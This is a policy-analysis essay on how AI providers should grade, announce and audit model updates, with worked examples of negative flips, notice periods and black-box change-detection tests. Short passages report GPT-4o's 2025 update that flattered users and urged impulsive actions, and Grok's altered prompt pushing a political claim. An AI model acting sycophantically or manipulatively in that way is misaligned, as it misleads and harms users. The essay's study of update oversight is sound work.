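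The 30 new failures are negative flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides the flips by all the cases, which gives 3.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.3%. A rule would have to specify which rate it uses. If the old version had been right only half the time, the second rate would be twice the first.

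The same 2-point gain is compatible with very different updates. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss a measure, κ, that tells them apart:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which the two versions are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach by chance. In the bank's test, expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.836. A κ of 0 means the versions agree no more than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means they succeed and fail on the same cases.

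| Old errors fixed | New errors | Accuracy after the update | Share of working cases that break | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 92% | 0% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 30 | 92% | 3.3% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 80 | 92% | 8.9% | −0.10 |

In the last case, the bank would effectively be getting an unrelated model with a slightly better score.

The new errors may also harm the bank more than the old ones did. Its clerks already double-check the kinds of payslip that the old version misread, so the 50 fixes save them some time, but nobody is double-checking the 30 payslips that the new version has started to misread. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that even a switch from one wrong answer to another can cause trouble, because people develop ways of coping with a model's usual mistakes.

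Their study, mostly by researchers at Apple, tested updates to open models such as the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. They retrained the same task-specific add-on for each version and found negative flips on a range of tasks. They then trained a "compatibility adapter" that drew on the old version where the new one was going wrong, which cut flips by up to 40%. Providers can therefore reduce flips before release, and a rule that counted flips would give them a reason to. A threshold of zero would be unrealistic, however, because *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found flips after even the slightest changes to training.

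Some of the changes counted between versions may be due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and looked for changes too large to attribute to random variation. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, which did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It gained in economics, law and psychology but lost ground in physics. In a second pair of models, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and performance got worse on 12.7% of the questions, but chance alone could have produced that many declines.

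Cacioli also compared these results with the usual method of asking each question once. For the Llama pair, a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. A threshold based on flips would therefore have to require repeated runs, or providers and deployers would argue about changes that were only noise.

Ideally, a provider would predict which cases an update will flip and warn the affected customers. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips in six updates to small open models, using tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. (In one flip, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new version chose the howler monkey.) They tried signals such as the new version's confidence and how differently the two versions rated the same text, but no signal worked best across all tasks and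 updates.

Confidence looked promising on one multiple-choice test when the researchers already knew which questions the old version had answered correctly. Given one flip and one case that stayed correct, it ranked the flip as riskier 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which API customers lack. For now, the bank can find its 30 failures only by running the new version on its own applications.

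### Grading by the deployer's use

An update that makes a model slightly more likely to recommend caution might not matter to a shop, but it could change who gets a hospital bed. CERRE notes that a system can move into a higher legal risk tier just because somebody applies it in a new area, and that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to discern. Often only the deployer knows what it uses the model for.

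Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical update that clearly counts as major only under this criterion. For eight months, doctors have used an AI system to help decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. New software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, so the provider retrains the system on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly and stays within the limits set in the system's legal assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations change for some borderline patients.

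Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows the system's advice to wait, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system was introduced, but neither can show that the doctor knew the system had begun to treat elderly patients differently. This is the most serious kind of update opacity, because the update looked safe on every aggregate measure.

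How a deployer uses the model cannot be the only criterion for a major change, because the deployer can assess an update only after learning that it is coming. This criterion works better as a second stage, after the provider has graded the update.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty:

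- The capability trigger applies if an update moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous ability that it lacked before. The provider must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
- The drift trigger applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold. An example is a change in how often the model follows a required output format. The provider must update its documentation.
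- The component trigger applies if the provider changes a part around the weights, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the router, a tool or the amount of computation allowed per answer. The provider must record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed period.

The proposal grades changes by both component and behaviour, so one method can catch what the other misses. The component trigger requires no measurement, so it would have put Anthropic's changes to Claude Code on record even though the company's tests showed no decline. The drift trigger could have caught the 2023 GPT-4 update that capitalised a yes-or-no answer, if its prompts had included a similar question.

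Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and give no figures. They also leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift should count. Anyone adopting the scheme would have to settle these points.

The scheme has two other gaps for deployers. Even severe drift requires only updated documentation, so an update that broke half the customers' software without changing the model's capabilities would never require re-evaluation. Large drift should count as major even when capabilities stay the same. The component trigger, read literally, covers the parts around the weights but not the weights, so a small change to the weights that stayed below the other two thresholds would not need a log entry. Requiring a log entry for every behavioural update would close that gap.

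### Two updates that tests or reviews missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it first attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

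The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, but none of those tests was designed to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company concluded that it should test for such quirks as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

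Grading by part would have ranked this update high because OpenAI had trained the model further, but it would have ranked other rounds of training just as high. In a blog post about the episode, Willison (2025) put the number of major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o since its launch at five. Grading by compute would probably have missed the problem, since adjusting a model's manner normally takes a small fraction of the compute used in its original training.

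Grading by measured behaviour failed here because nobody had measured sycophancy. A broad drift test might have picked up a change in tone even if nobody had thought to test for sycophancy, though that is speculation. Had the deployers been using this version, grading by use would have distinguished well between them. A company offering emotional support would have considered the change major, while the bank's checker, which returns names and numbers, might not have been affected at all. The best warning available was the testers' unease, which a grading system based only on numbers would have left out.

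The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts there, instructing the model to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had not announced new weights, and a few lines of text were enough to alter Grok's public answers.

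Graded by compute, this change would have received the lowest grade. Scores on a capability benchmark might not have changed either, since a model can solve equations as well as before and still change the subject when asked about baseball. Grading by part would have caught the change immediately, as would a drift test that ran ordinary questions on the live service.

But providers can only grade updates that go through review. xAI acknowledged that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, and promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts. A tiered duty would similarly need to require that nobody at the provider can change a live system without creating a record.

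### Small changes that add up

Small updates can add up to a large one, as small changes to a tablet can. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for this by measuring from the system's state at deployment. Their rule is to disclose an update when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is a list of measurements taken at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same list after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the largest distance that needs no disclosure. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding measurements.

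Suppose the bank's checker reads 92% of applications correctly at launch and flags 6% for a clerk. Each of the next three updates lowers the share read correctly by half a point and raises the share flagged by one point, for a combined change of 1.5 points. With ε set at 4 points, none of the updates would trigger disclosure if each were compared only with the version before it. The third would trigger disclosure if compared with the launch version, because the combined change would by then be 4.5 points.

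Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the same way of adding differences, because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. But changes in opposite directions cancel out, so if a fourth update undid all the earlier ones, the distance from launch would return to zero, even though the bank might have rewritten its prompt to suit the third version. To account for this, a provider could also publish the running total of all the distances, which here would be 9 points.

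A provider may have thousands of customers that launched their products on different dates. It could publish every version's results on one fixed set of tests, and each deployer could then compare the latest version with the one it launched on.

### Tuning to the tests

Once a score determines a provider's legal duties, the provider has a reason to protect the score. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimise for the reference tests while the model's behaviour changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders a set of tests that the provider cannot see, but acknowledge that neither would eliminate the problem.

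Changing the tests makes it harder to track small changes, because a score on this year's questions cannot be compared directly with a score on last year's. A regulator could use both a fixed public set of questions, to show cumulative drift, and a changing private set, to show whether the public results could be trusted. The regulator would have reason to investigate if a model's private results moved while its public results stayed perfectly stable. Testers would need to run any older model versions still in service on each new private set.

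Deployers' own tests also help, because a provider cannot tune a model to payslips it has never seen. If the bank shared its test cases, the provider could warn it more precisely, but the bank would lose some of that protection. It might therefore share half of the cases and keep the rest private.

Providers could also split one large update into several small ones so that none counts as major, but they gain little from this if changes are measured from a fixed baseline. A trigger based on which part changed is crude but worth keeping, because providers cannot avoid it by tuning the update.

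### Uses the provider cannot foresee

OpenAI acknowledged after the sycophancy episode that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Williams and colleagues similarly note that a model's original developer is unlikely to be able to predict all the risks that arise when other businesses modify it. A provider might reasonably object to a rule that punished it for misjudging how an update would affect a product it had never heard of.

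The rule could instead hold the provider responsible only for what it knew or could have measured. Deployers that wanted more could register the features they rely on, much as medical device makers specify their requirements to suppliers. The provider would then treat a change to a registered feature as at least moderate for those customers. The bank would not have to reveal its prompts or its customers' data.

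Deployers' reports could also raise an update's tier for everyone. If a dozen companies reported broken output during a trial of the new version, the provider would have evidence that its own tests had missed something. Small deployers would benefit most, because many have no test set and would otherwise depend entirely on the provider's grade.

### Borderline cases

The provider makes the initial decision and may be tempted to choose the lower tier. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's scheme, a provider that treats an update as too small to disclose takes documented responsibility for that judgement, which others can review later. For example, the provider might have to record its test results and its reason for choosing the tier before release. An auditor investigating a series of failures could then see whether the provider had made a reasonable mistake or had never checked the update's effects.

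However, somebody outside the company should set the thresholds. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard them as a policy choice with no objectively right answer, and suggest informing that choice with data on how many modified models each threshold would catch. A regulator could ask providers to apply several candidate thresholds to the previous year's updates. A threshold is too low if the bank would have received 200 warnings under it, and too high or based on the wrong test if it would have missed an update that led to widespread complaints.

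The middle tier is a sensible default for cases that remain doubtful, and the EU uses the same default for unclassified changes to medicines. This tier gives deployers a warning without requiring a full re-evaluation each time an engineer tries something new.

### An illustrative set of tiers

Providers can combine these criteria by placing each update in the highest tier for which it meets any condition. A good average score would then not offset a large number of negative flips, and a low compute figure would not lower the tier of an update that changes a safety classifier. Each deployer could still treat an update as more serious for its own product.

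The percentages below are placeholders that a regulator would need to test against past updates. The bank's update, which broke 3.3% of working cases, would be moderate. The change to Grok's prompt would start as moderate because of the part it altered, but a test with ordinary questions would probably have raised it to major. The GPT-4o update would have been major if OpenAI had taken its testers' doubts into account.

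| Tier | Any one of these is enough | What the provider must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Any other behavioural update, if repeated tests show no change beyond normal variation | Make a dated log entry | OpenAI's speed increase of February 2026, with unchanged weights |
| Moderate | At least 1% of working cases newly fail; drift from an earlier baseline passes the threshold; the update changes a system prompt, safety classifier or default setting; a registered feature changes; the type of change is unfamiliar | Warn affected deployers in advance and advise them what to retest | Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies |
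| Major | At least 5% of working cases newly fail; the model gains a dangerous capability or its refusals change markedly; another model replaces the one behind a specific name; training passes a compute threshold; the provider's testers have unresolved concerns | Re-evaluate the system in full and give deployers the longest warning, possibly with outside review | Google's rerouting of gemini-3.7-flash; OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 |

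## What a notice should say, to whom and how early

Once an update has a tier, the bank knows how seriously to take it. Its engineers also need to know what changed, what to test and how long they have. Suppose the provider plans to replace the image encoder in the model behind the document checker. This invented notice, dated 1 March 2027, contains what they would need:

| Part of the notice | What the provider might write |
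|---|---|
| Version and effective date | On 3 May, the alias reader-latest moves from the September snapshot to the March snapshot |
| Layer changed | New image encoder in the model; same system prompt, classifiers and router |
| Reason | The old encoder misreads small print and costs more to run |
| Measured differences | Accuracy on our document tests rises from 90% to 92%; about 3% of pages that worked now fail, mostly angled photographs of two-column forms |
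| Affected uses | Retest anything that reads photographed forms; text-only uses should see no change |
| How to test | Call the March snapshot by its own name from today; we supply 500 sample pages |
| Old version | The September snapshot stays available until 30 September |

The notice should give the reason for the update because it affects what the bank does next. The bank could offer to pay to keep using the old version for longer if the provider wants to save money, but it should switch quickly if the old encoder has a security flaw.

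The line on affected uses saves customers the most work. Google wrote a good one in September 2026 for a new version of its Antigravity agent. Customers who ran the agent on Google's servers and read only its final text had to change one name in their code. Those who ran its tools on their own machines also had to handle renamed parameters and a different way of editing files. Google kept the old version running for 18 days.

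Providers more often describe changes in cost, speed and commands than changes in accuracy. On 1 December 2026 Google announced that it would start routing requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements. Google warned that Carbon can spend longer thinking about complex tasks, which costs more and delays the answer, and listed three settings to check. The notice had no accuracy figures, so a bank using Argon could have adjusted its time limits but would not have known which documents to retest.

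### Finding out what got worse

A provider can report only the regressions it has found. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a partly automatic method for finding them. A ChangeList is a searchable report of the slices of data on which an update made a model better or worse. A slice is a group of cases with something in common, such as photographs taken in dim light.

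The method has three steps. Software first converts each test case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and finds clusters where the two model versions perform differently. A person then gives each cluster a name, such as "historic photos", and labels a small sample to check that the name fits. Finally, a web page lets customers search the clusters by text or image and look for new ones.

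Eyuboglu and colleagues applied the method to six real updates between 2020 and 2022, three to image-tagging services and three to language models. They found more than 100 slices with significant changes, including 63 that got worse. Google's image tagger improved overall, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white pictures fell by 17.7 percentage points, which a newspaper searching its archive would have wanted to know. Microsoft described its own update in the release note only as "general performance and AI quality improvements".

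The researchers also propose two summary numbers that a provider could print in any notice. The performance shift, μ, is the average improvement per case. The inconsistency, σ, measures how unevenly the improvement falls. When each answer is simply right or wrong,

σ² = (share of cases whose result changed) − μ²

The bank's earlier test on 1,000 applications had 50 new successes and 30 new failures, so μ is 0.02 and σ is about 0.28. An update that fixed 20 cases and broke none would have the same μ but a σ of about 0.14. Like κ, σ shows which of two updates with the same average gain changed the results of more cases.

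A ChangeList can cover only the kinds of cases in the provider's test data, which may not include payslips. Slices can also be small. The one on which OpenAI's model did worst had 57 questions about basketball, so a few answers could noticeably change its score. In interviews, engineers and product managers said they wanted this sort of detail about updates but thought the method could be improved.

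In later research, Cacioli used repeated runs to separate real changes from chance, but Sheng and Lu found no dependable way to predict which answers an update would break. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) examines how to certify that an update stays within the limits its developer declared. Such a certificate would be useful in the notice's line on affected uses, where the provider tells text-only customers that they don't need to test.

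### Ninety days for a changed chip

Electronics companies have long sent each other notices of this kind. A chip maker might move production to another factory or change a chip's plastic casing after a customer has designed the chip into a car or a heart monitor. J-STD-046, a standard from the industry body JEDEC, sets out how suppliers should notify customers of major changes, meaning those that affect a part's form, fit, function or reliability.

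The supplier sends a product change notice at least 90 days before it first ships the changed part. The notice identifies the affected parts and describes the change, the reason for it and its expected effects. Customers have 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and the supplier may treat silence as acceptance. Customers that acknowledge the notice have the rest of the 90 days to examine data, test samples and raise objections.

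AI providers could copy most of this, including the rule about silence, which lets a supplier with thousands of customers proceed without getting a signature from each one. But customers can stockpile an old chip, which they can't do with a hosted model, so the date the old version becomes unavailable matters more for models.

Ninety days is also longer than some models last. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will redirect its name on 15 December, nine weeks later. A provider that releases models this quickly could offer long notice on selected versions and tell customers which ones to build on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* comes close to this by listing an earliest retirement date for each current model. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will not be retired before 9 November 2027.

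### Notice of retirement and notice of changed behaviour

Providers' firmest promises concern retirement. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Company | Notice before retirement | Notice before an alias moves | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, perhaps two weeks for previews | Logs moves of chat-latest on the day | Fail |
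| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Newer models have fixed names instead of aliases | Fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to 103 days for finished models in 2026 | Two weeks by email for "latest" aliases | Fail or go to another model |

Providers can give less notice than they promise. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. OpenAI's policy is to give twice that much notice for generally available models, and its schedule lists no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One developer complained of a shutdown "without required notice" in the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum.

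Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period, but recently with little to spare. In January 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 six months. Each retirement it scheduled for 2026 came 60 to 62 days after the announcement. Customers of Claude Opus 4.5 have from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 to switch models, and a bank that freezes software changes over the holidays would lose two or three of those weeks.

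Google's change log for October 2026 records the retirement of Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same day that Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's notice for its older Gemini 2.5 models was more confusing. On 18 September it told existing users that these models were not deprecated and would stay "until further notice". It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and on 1 December, 29 days later, began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Releasebot recorded.

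A long notice period also does not guarantee a long overlap, the time in which a deployer can run the old model and its replacement side by side. OpenAI gave six months' notice of GPT-5's shutdown, but the replacement it now recommends, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on 29 September, 73 days before the shutdown, according to OpenAI's change log. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini came out on 26 October, 46 days before that model's shutdown. Deployers could have moved to another model earlier, but might then have had to test twice. A rule should count the notice period from the day customers can call the replacement by name.

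Retirement notices would not have warned anyone about most of the failures described earlier, because the models stayed in service. Google's two-week email notice covers changes in behaviour, but only when a "latest" alias moves to a new model. A duty to announce major and moderate updates would therefore need notice periods separate from those for retirement.

### What deployers do with the time

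Deployers need the notice period for testing. *Test Before You Deploy*, the source of the small trial on Claude models, mainly proposes a workflow for this. Chishti and colleagues start with a "production contract", an internal document (not an agreement with the provider) that lists the behaviours the deployer's product needs. The deployer then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, runs each test several times and records the model's name and the time. A gate compares each group's results with a threshold and blocks the update if any group fails.

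In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted JSON every time and write no code that fails a security check. The bank might use these groups:

- Format: every reply is valid JSON with no text around it.
- Extraction: the employer, pay and dates are right on at least 90% of applications.
- Altered documents: the checker flags every doctored payslip in the test set.

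If a new version read payslips better but missed one doctored document, the gate would block it. The engineers could then stay on the old model, or they could reword the prompt or change how the software handles the reply, and test again. The bank can't refuse some changes, such as a stricter classifier, so it needs a separate fallback for them. For example, it might send all documents to clerks if its tests failed after such a change.

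Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition, and perfect scores are hard to interpret. A model that misses 3% of doctored payslips would catch every one in a set of 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Strict limits can also block a good model. If one reply in 1,000 is badly formatted, a run of 1,000 tests will contain at least one failure about 63% of the time. The bank would do better to have its software request a new reply after a formatting error, and to set the threshold at an error rate the software can handle.

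Ma and colleagues recommend setting thresholds for slices of data as well, because individual answers change too often for every change to block an update, and an overall average hides too many of those changes. The bank could set one threshold for each large payroll company. It could not save time by testing only the documents on which the model's answers vary between runs, because 63.8% of the negative flips (right answers that became wrong after an update) in the study occurred on inputs where the model had given the same answer in all 20 runs.

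Engineers may also have to rewrite prompts. On one collection of comments, a detailed instruction worked best with four successive OpenAI models, but with the fifth it scored 8.7 percentage points lower than a prompt containing two examples. A deployer that tested only its existing prompt might have rejected a model that it could have used with another prompt.

### Three calendars from one notice

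Deployers who received the invented notice of 1 March would have very different amounts of work to do. The dates below are rough estimates for a shop's customer-service chatbot, the bank's checker and the medical software that advises patients how soon to see a doctor.

| Step | Shop chatbot | Bank's checker | Medical software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice and plan tests | 1 March | 1–3 March | 1–5 March |
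| Run tests on both versions | 2 March | 4–5 March | 8–19 March |
| Examine changes, adjust and retest | 3–5 March | 8–19 March | 22 March–23 April |
| Try the new version on live requests | 8–10 March | 22 March–2 April | 26 April–21 May |
| Get internal approval | 11 March | 5–9 April | 24 May–11 June |
| Switch | 12 March | 12–26 April | 14–25 June |

The bank can run 1,000 past applications five times on each version, 10,000 requests in all, in a day or two. The clerks then check the 80 applications whose results changed. They find that many of the 30 new failures come from two-column payslips, and an engineer adds an example of one to the prompt. For two weeks the bank runs the new version on live applications alongside the old one, but the clerks act only on the old version's results. A risk committee then reviews the evidence, and the bank moves its branches to the new version gradually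 so that it can go back if something goes wrong.

The shop can finish in under two weeks because it can tolerate more mistakes. If the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, a customer is annoyed and the shop corrects the prompt that afternoon. The shop can therefore try the new version on a few real customers after reading some saved conversations.

The medical company needs nearly four months even if FDA has already approved its plan for adopting new snapshots. Clinicians have to judge whether a changed answer is dangerous, and rare emergencies may not turn up in a short trial. The company must also document that the new version met the criteria in the plan. If the model misses more emergencies than the plan permits, the company has to find another model or make a new submission to FDA, which could take months more.

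The 14 days Google gave users of Gemini 4 Argon would be enough for the shop. Anthropic's 60 days would just cover the bank's eight weeks. Of the periods the companies promise or have recently given, only OpenAI's full six months would cover the medical company. The three months for GPT-4o would be too short.

A reasonable rule might require two weeks' notice of a moderate update and, for a major one, 60 days in which the old and new models are both available. Deployers of regulated products could register for a longer overlap, and might have to pay for it, since keeping an old model running uses computers that the provider could use for something else. OpenAI already tells developers that some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Urgent safety fixes would need different timing, and notice would sometimes come after the change.

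### Deployers who buy through a cloud host

Many deployers rent a model from a cloud host and have no direct relationship with the model's developer. The host may be the only company with their email addresses. Anthropic emails customers of its own API before it retires a model, but tells those on cloud platforms, even platforms that Anthropic operates, to look up the dates themselves.

A model's retirement date can differ by months between the developer's own API and a cloud platform. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A bank on Bedrock that acted on Anthropic's date would have hurried unnecessarily. Relying on a date that was too late would be worse, because the bank's requests could start to fail before it had tested a replacement.

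Companies that host models can pass notices on to their customers. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, emails its customers before a model is retired. But for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, it may adjust its notice periods to fit the provider's schedule, so it can't promise customers more notice than the provider gives it.

A workable duty would require the provider to notify its hosts as early as it notifies its direct customers. Each host would then have to forward the notice within a few days, adding its own dates and any changes to its own filters. Drug suppliers already keep a list of everyone authorised to rely on their master files. An AI provider would keep a similar list of its hosts and direct customers, and each host would list its own customers.

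### Keeping notices readable

Releasebot lists 13 dated entries for Google's Gemini API between 2 November and 3 December 2026, covering voices, video, file formats and new models. A deployer that used only Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to act on just one of them, the entry of 2 November. The entry of 1 December confirmed that the change had happened. An engineer skimming through the 11 unrelated entries might easily have missed the one that required action.

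Software can skim notices for businesses if providers publish them in a form it can read. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API*, a developer who pinned different models for different features asked for this so that a program could warn of any model close to retirement. OpenAI's API now has an optional field for a model's shutdown date. Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025) describes how every reply from a deprecated model carries the retirement date in a header, a line of data that accompanies the answer. The date therefore reaches a product even if its engineers have changed jobs and its contact address no longer works.

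Both features concern retirement. Only two of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored publish a machine-readable feed of their change logs. With a feed that had the fields of the invented notice, the bank could start its tests automatically when an update affected image reading, and file the rest for a monthly review. It could use the provider's tier to choose between phoning an engineer and adding a line to a report.

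A single official record would also help when messages disagree. The forum thread *Deprecation notice*, which relays a 2026 email from OpenAI about model shutdowns, includes a correction saying that one model, text-embedding-3-small, was not being retired. Deployers who had acted on the original email could have begun replacing a model they were free to keep. Later that year, another thread on OpenAI's forum noted that a shutdown email about speech models had no matching entry on the company's deprecations page. The page now lists those models.

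### Early notice and commercial plans

A provider may object that early notices would reveal its plans to competitors. If it told customers in March that a much better document reader would arrive in May, rivals could adjust their prices or launch their own products sooner. A confidentiality clause would give little protection, since a large provider has thousands of customers and some of them are also competitors.

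On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest to it. To give customers two weeks' notice of the switch, Google would have had to tell them before the launch that a change was coming. A notice that gave only the date would have kept most details of the launch secret, but customers could not have tested the new model before the switch.

The provider can avoid most of this conflict by launching the new model under its own name and moving the alias later. By the time the alias moves, competitors can already see the model and customers can already test it. Google would have had to pay to run both versions for a few more weeks, and users of the alias would have waited longer for the improvement unless they switched themselves.

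Changes to the system layer are harder for customers to test before launch, because they usually cannot call a new classifier or router by name. The provider could offer a test address where the new component is already running. It would need to say which requests the component affects and when it will reach everyone, but not how it works. Even this limited notice could help people evade a classifier that blocks misuse, so the provider might give the bank a sample of newly blocked passport photographs and keep the blocking rule confidential.

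## How to check that changes were reported

If the bank's clerks see a jump in flagged payslips in a week when the provider's change log has no entries, the bank might suspect a silent update. To support a complaint, it would need evidence that something changed and that the change was large enough to require notice. An auditor might also want to know whether the model now answering the bank's requests is the one the provider tested for safety.

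Whether a model has changed, whether the change matters to customers, and whether the model is the one described in its safety report are separate questions. A move to new chips can shift a model's outputs slightly without affecting any customer. A model can also stay the same for a year and still not be the version in the safety report. Tests that use only a model's outputs are fairly good at detecting changes but less good at showing how much they matter. Outsiders can rarely use such tests to confirm that a closed model is the one a safety report describes.

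### Comparing two batches of answers

An unchanged model often answers the same question differently the second time, so the bank cannot detect a change by repeating an old question and comparing the answers. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve this. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services that ran two open models, and to their own copies of the same models. With randomness off, the services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies.

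A tester therefore has to compare batches of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that works roughly like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each passage from a reference (batch A) and ten from the service under test (batch B). The reference can be a copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date.
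3. Take pairs of continuations of the same passage and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate a distance, D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2S(A,B), where S is the average number of matches within a batch or between the two.
5. Shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

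If two answers from the same batch match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different batches match at 9, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For two batches from an unchanged model, D would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which Gao and colleagues had quantized a model or added a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies machine-written text. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16. The test also detected fine-tuning on code, although the test passages came from Wikipedia. Training on code had changed how the model wrote about other subjects, so a tester may not need to guess what a provider changed.

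In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a different model's would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter outputs. All of Perplexity's services failed the test, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers did not share results with the companies before publication.

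The bank has no copy of its provider's closed model, so it would have to save a batch of answers at launch and compare later answers with them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that requires a full local copy of the model, so most deployers couldn't use it. A saved batch can show that the model has changed since launch, but not that the launch version was the one in the safety report. To check that, the safety evaluators would have to save a batch during their own tests and file it with a regulator.

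A large distance does not necessarily mean worse results. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The bank would still have to run its payslips through the model to find out whether a detected change had made its results worse.

### Tests that read a single token

A bank that wanted to check for changes every hour would need something cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Before a model chooses a token, it gives each candidate a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers wobble from request to request, so the researchers average several readings from each period and calculate

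S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. They then shuffle the readings to see how large S could be by chance.

In tests on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models, the method ranked the changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but performed poorly when the training altered only a small add-on module. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. On the same benchmark, Model Equality Testing scored 67% and would cost $146 a year.

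Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 services. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real updates. The researchers did use a strict threshold, though, counting only shifts that exceeded the service's usual variation by at least 12 standard deviations.

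The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which many services don't provide. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025.

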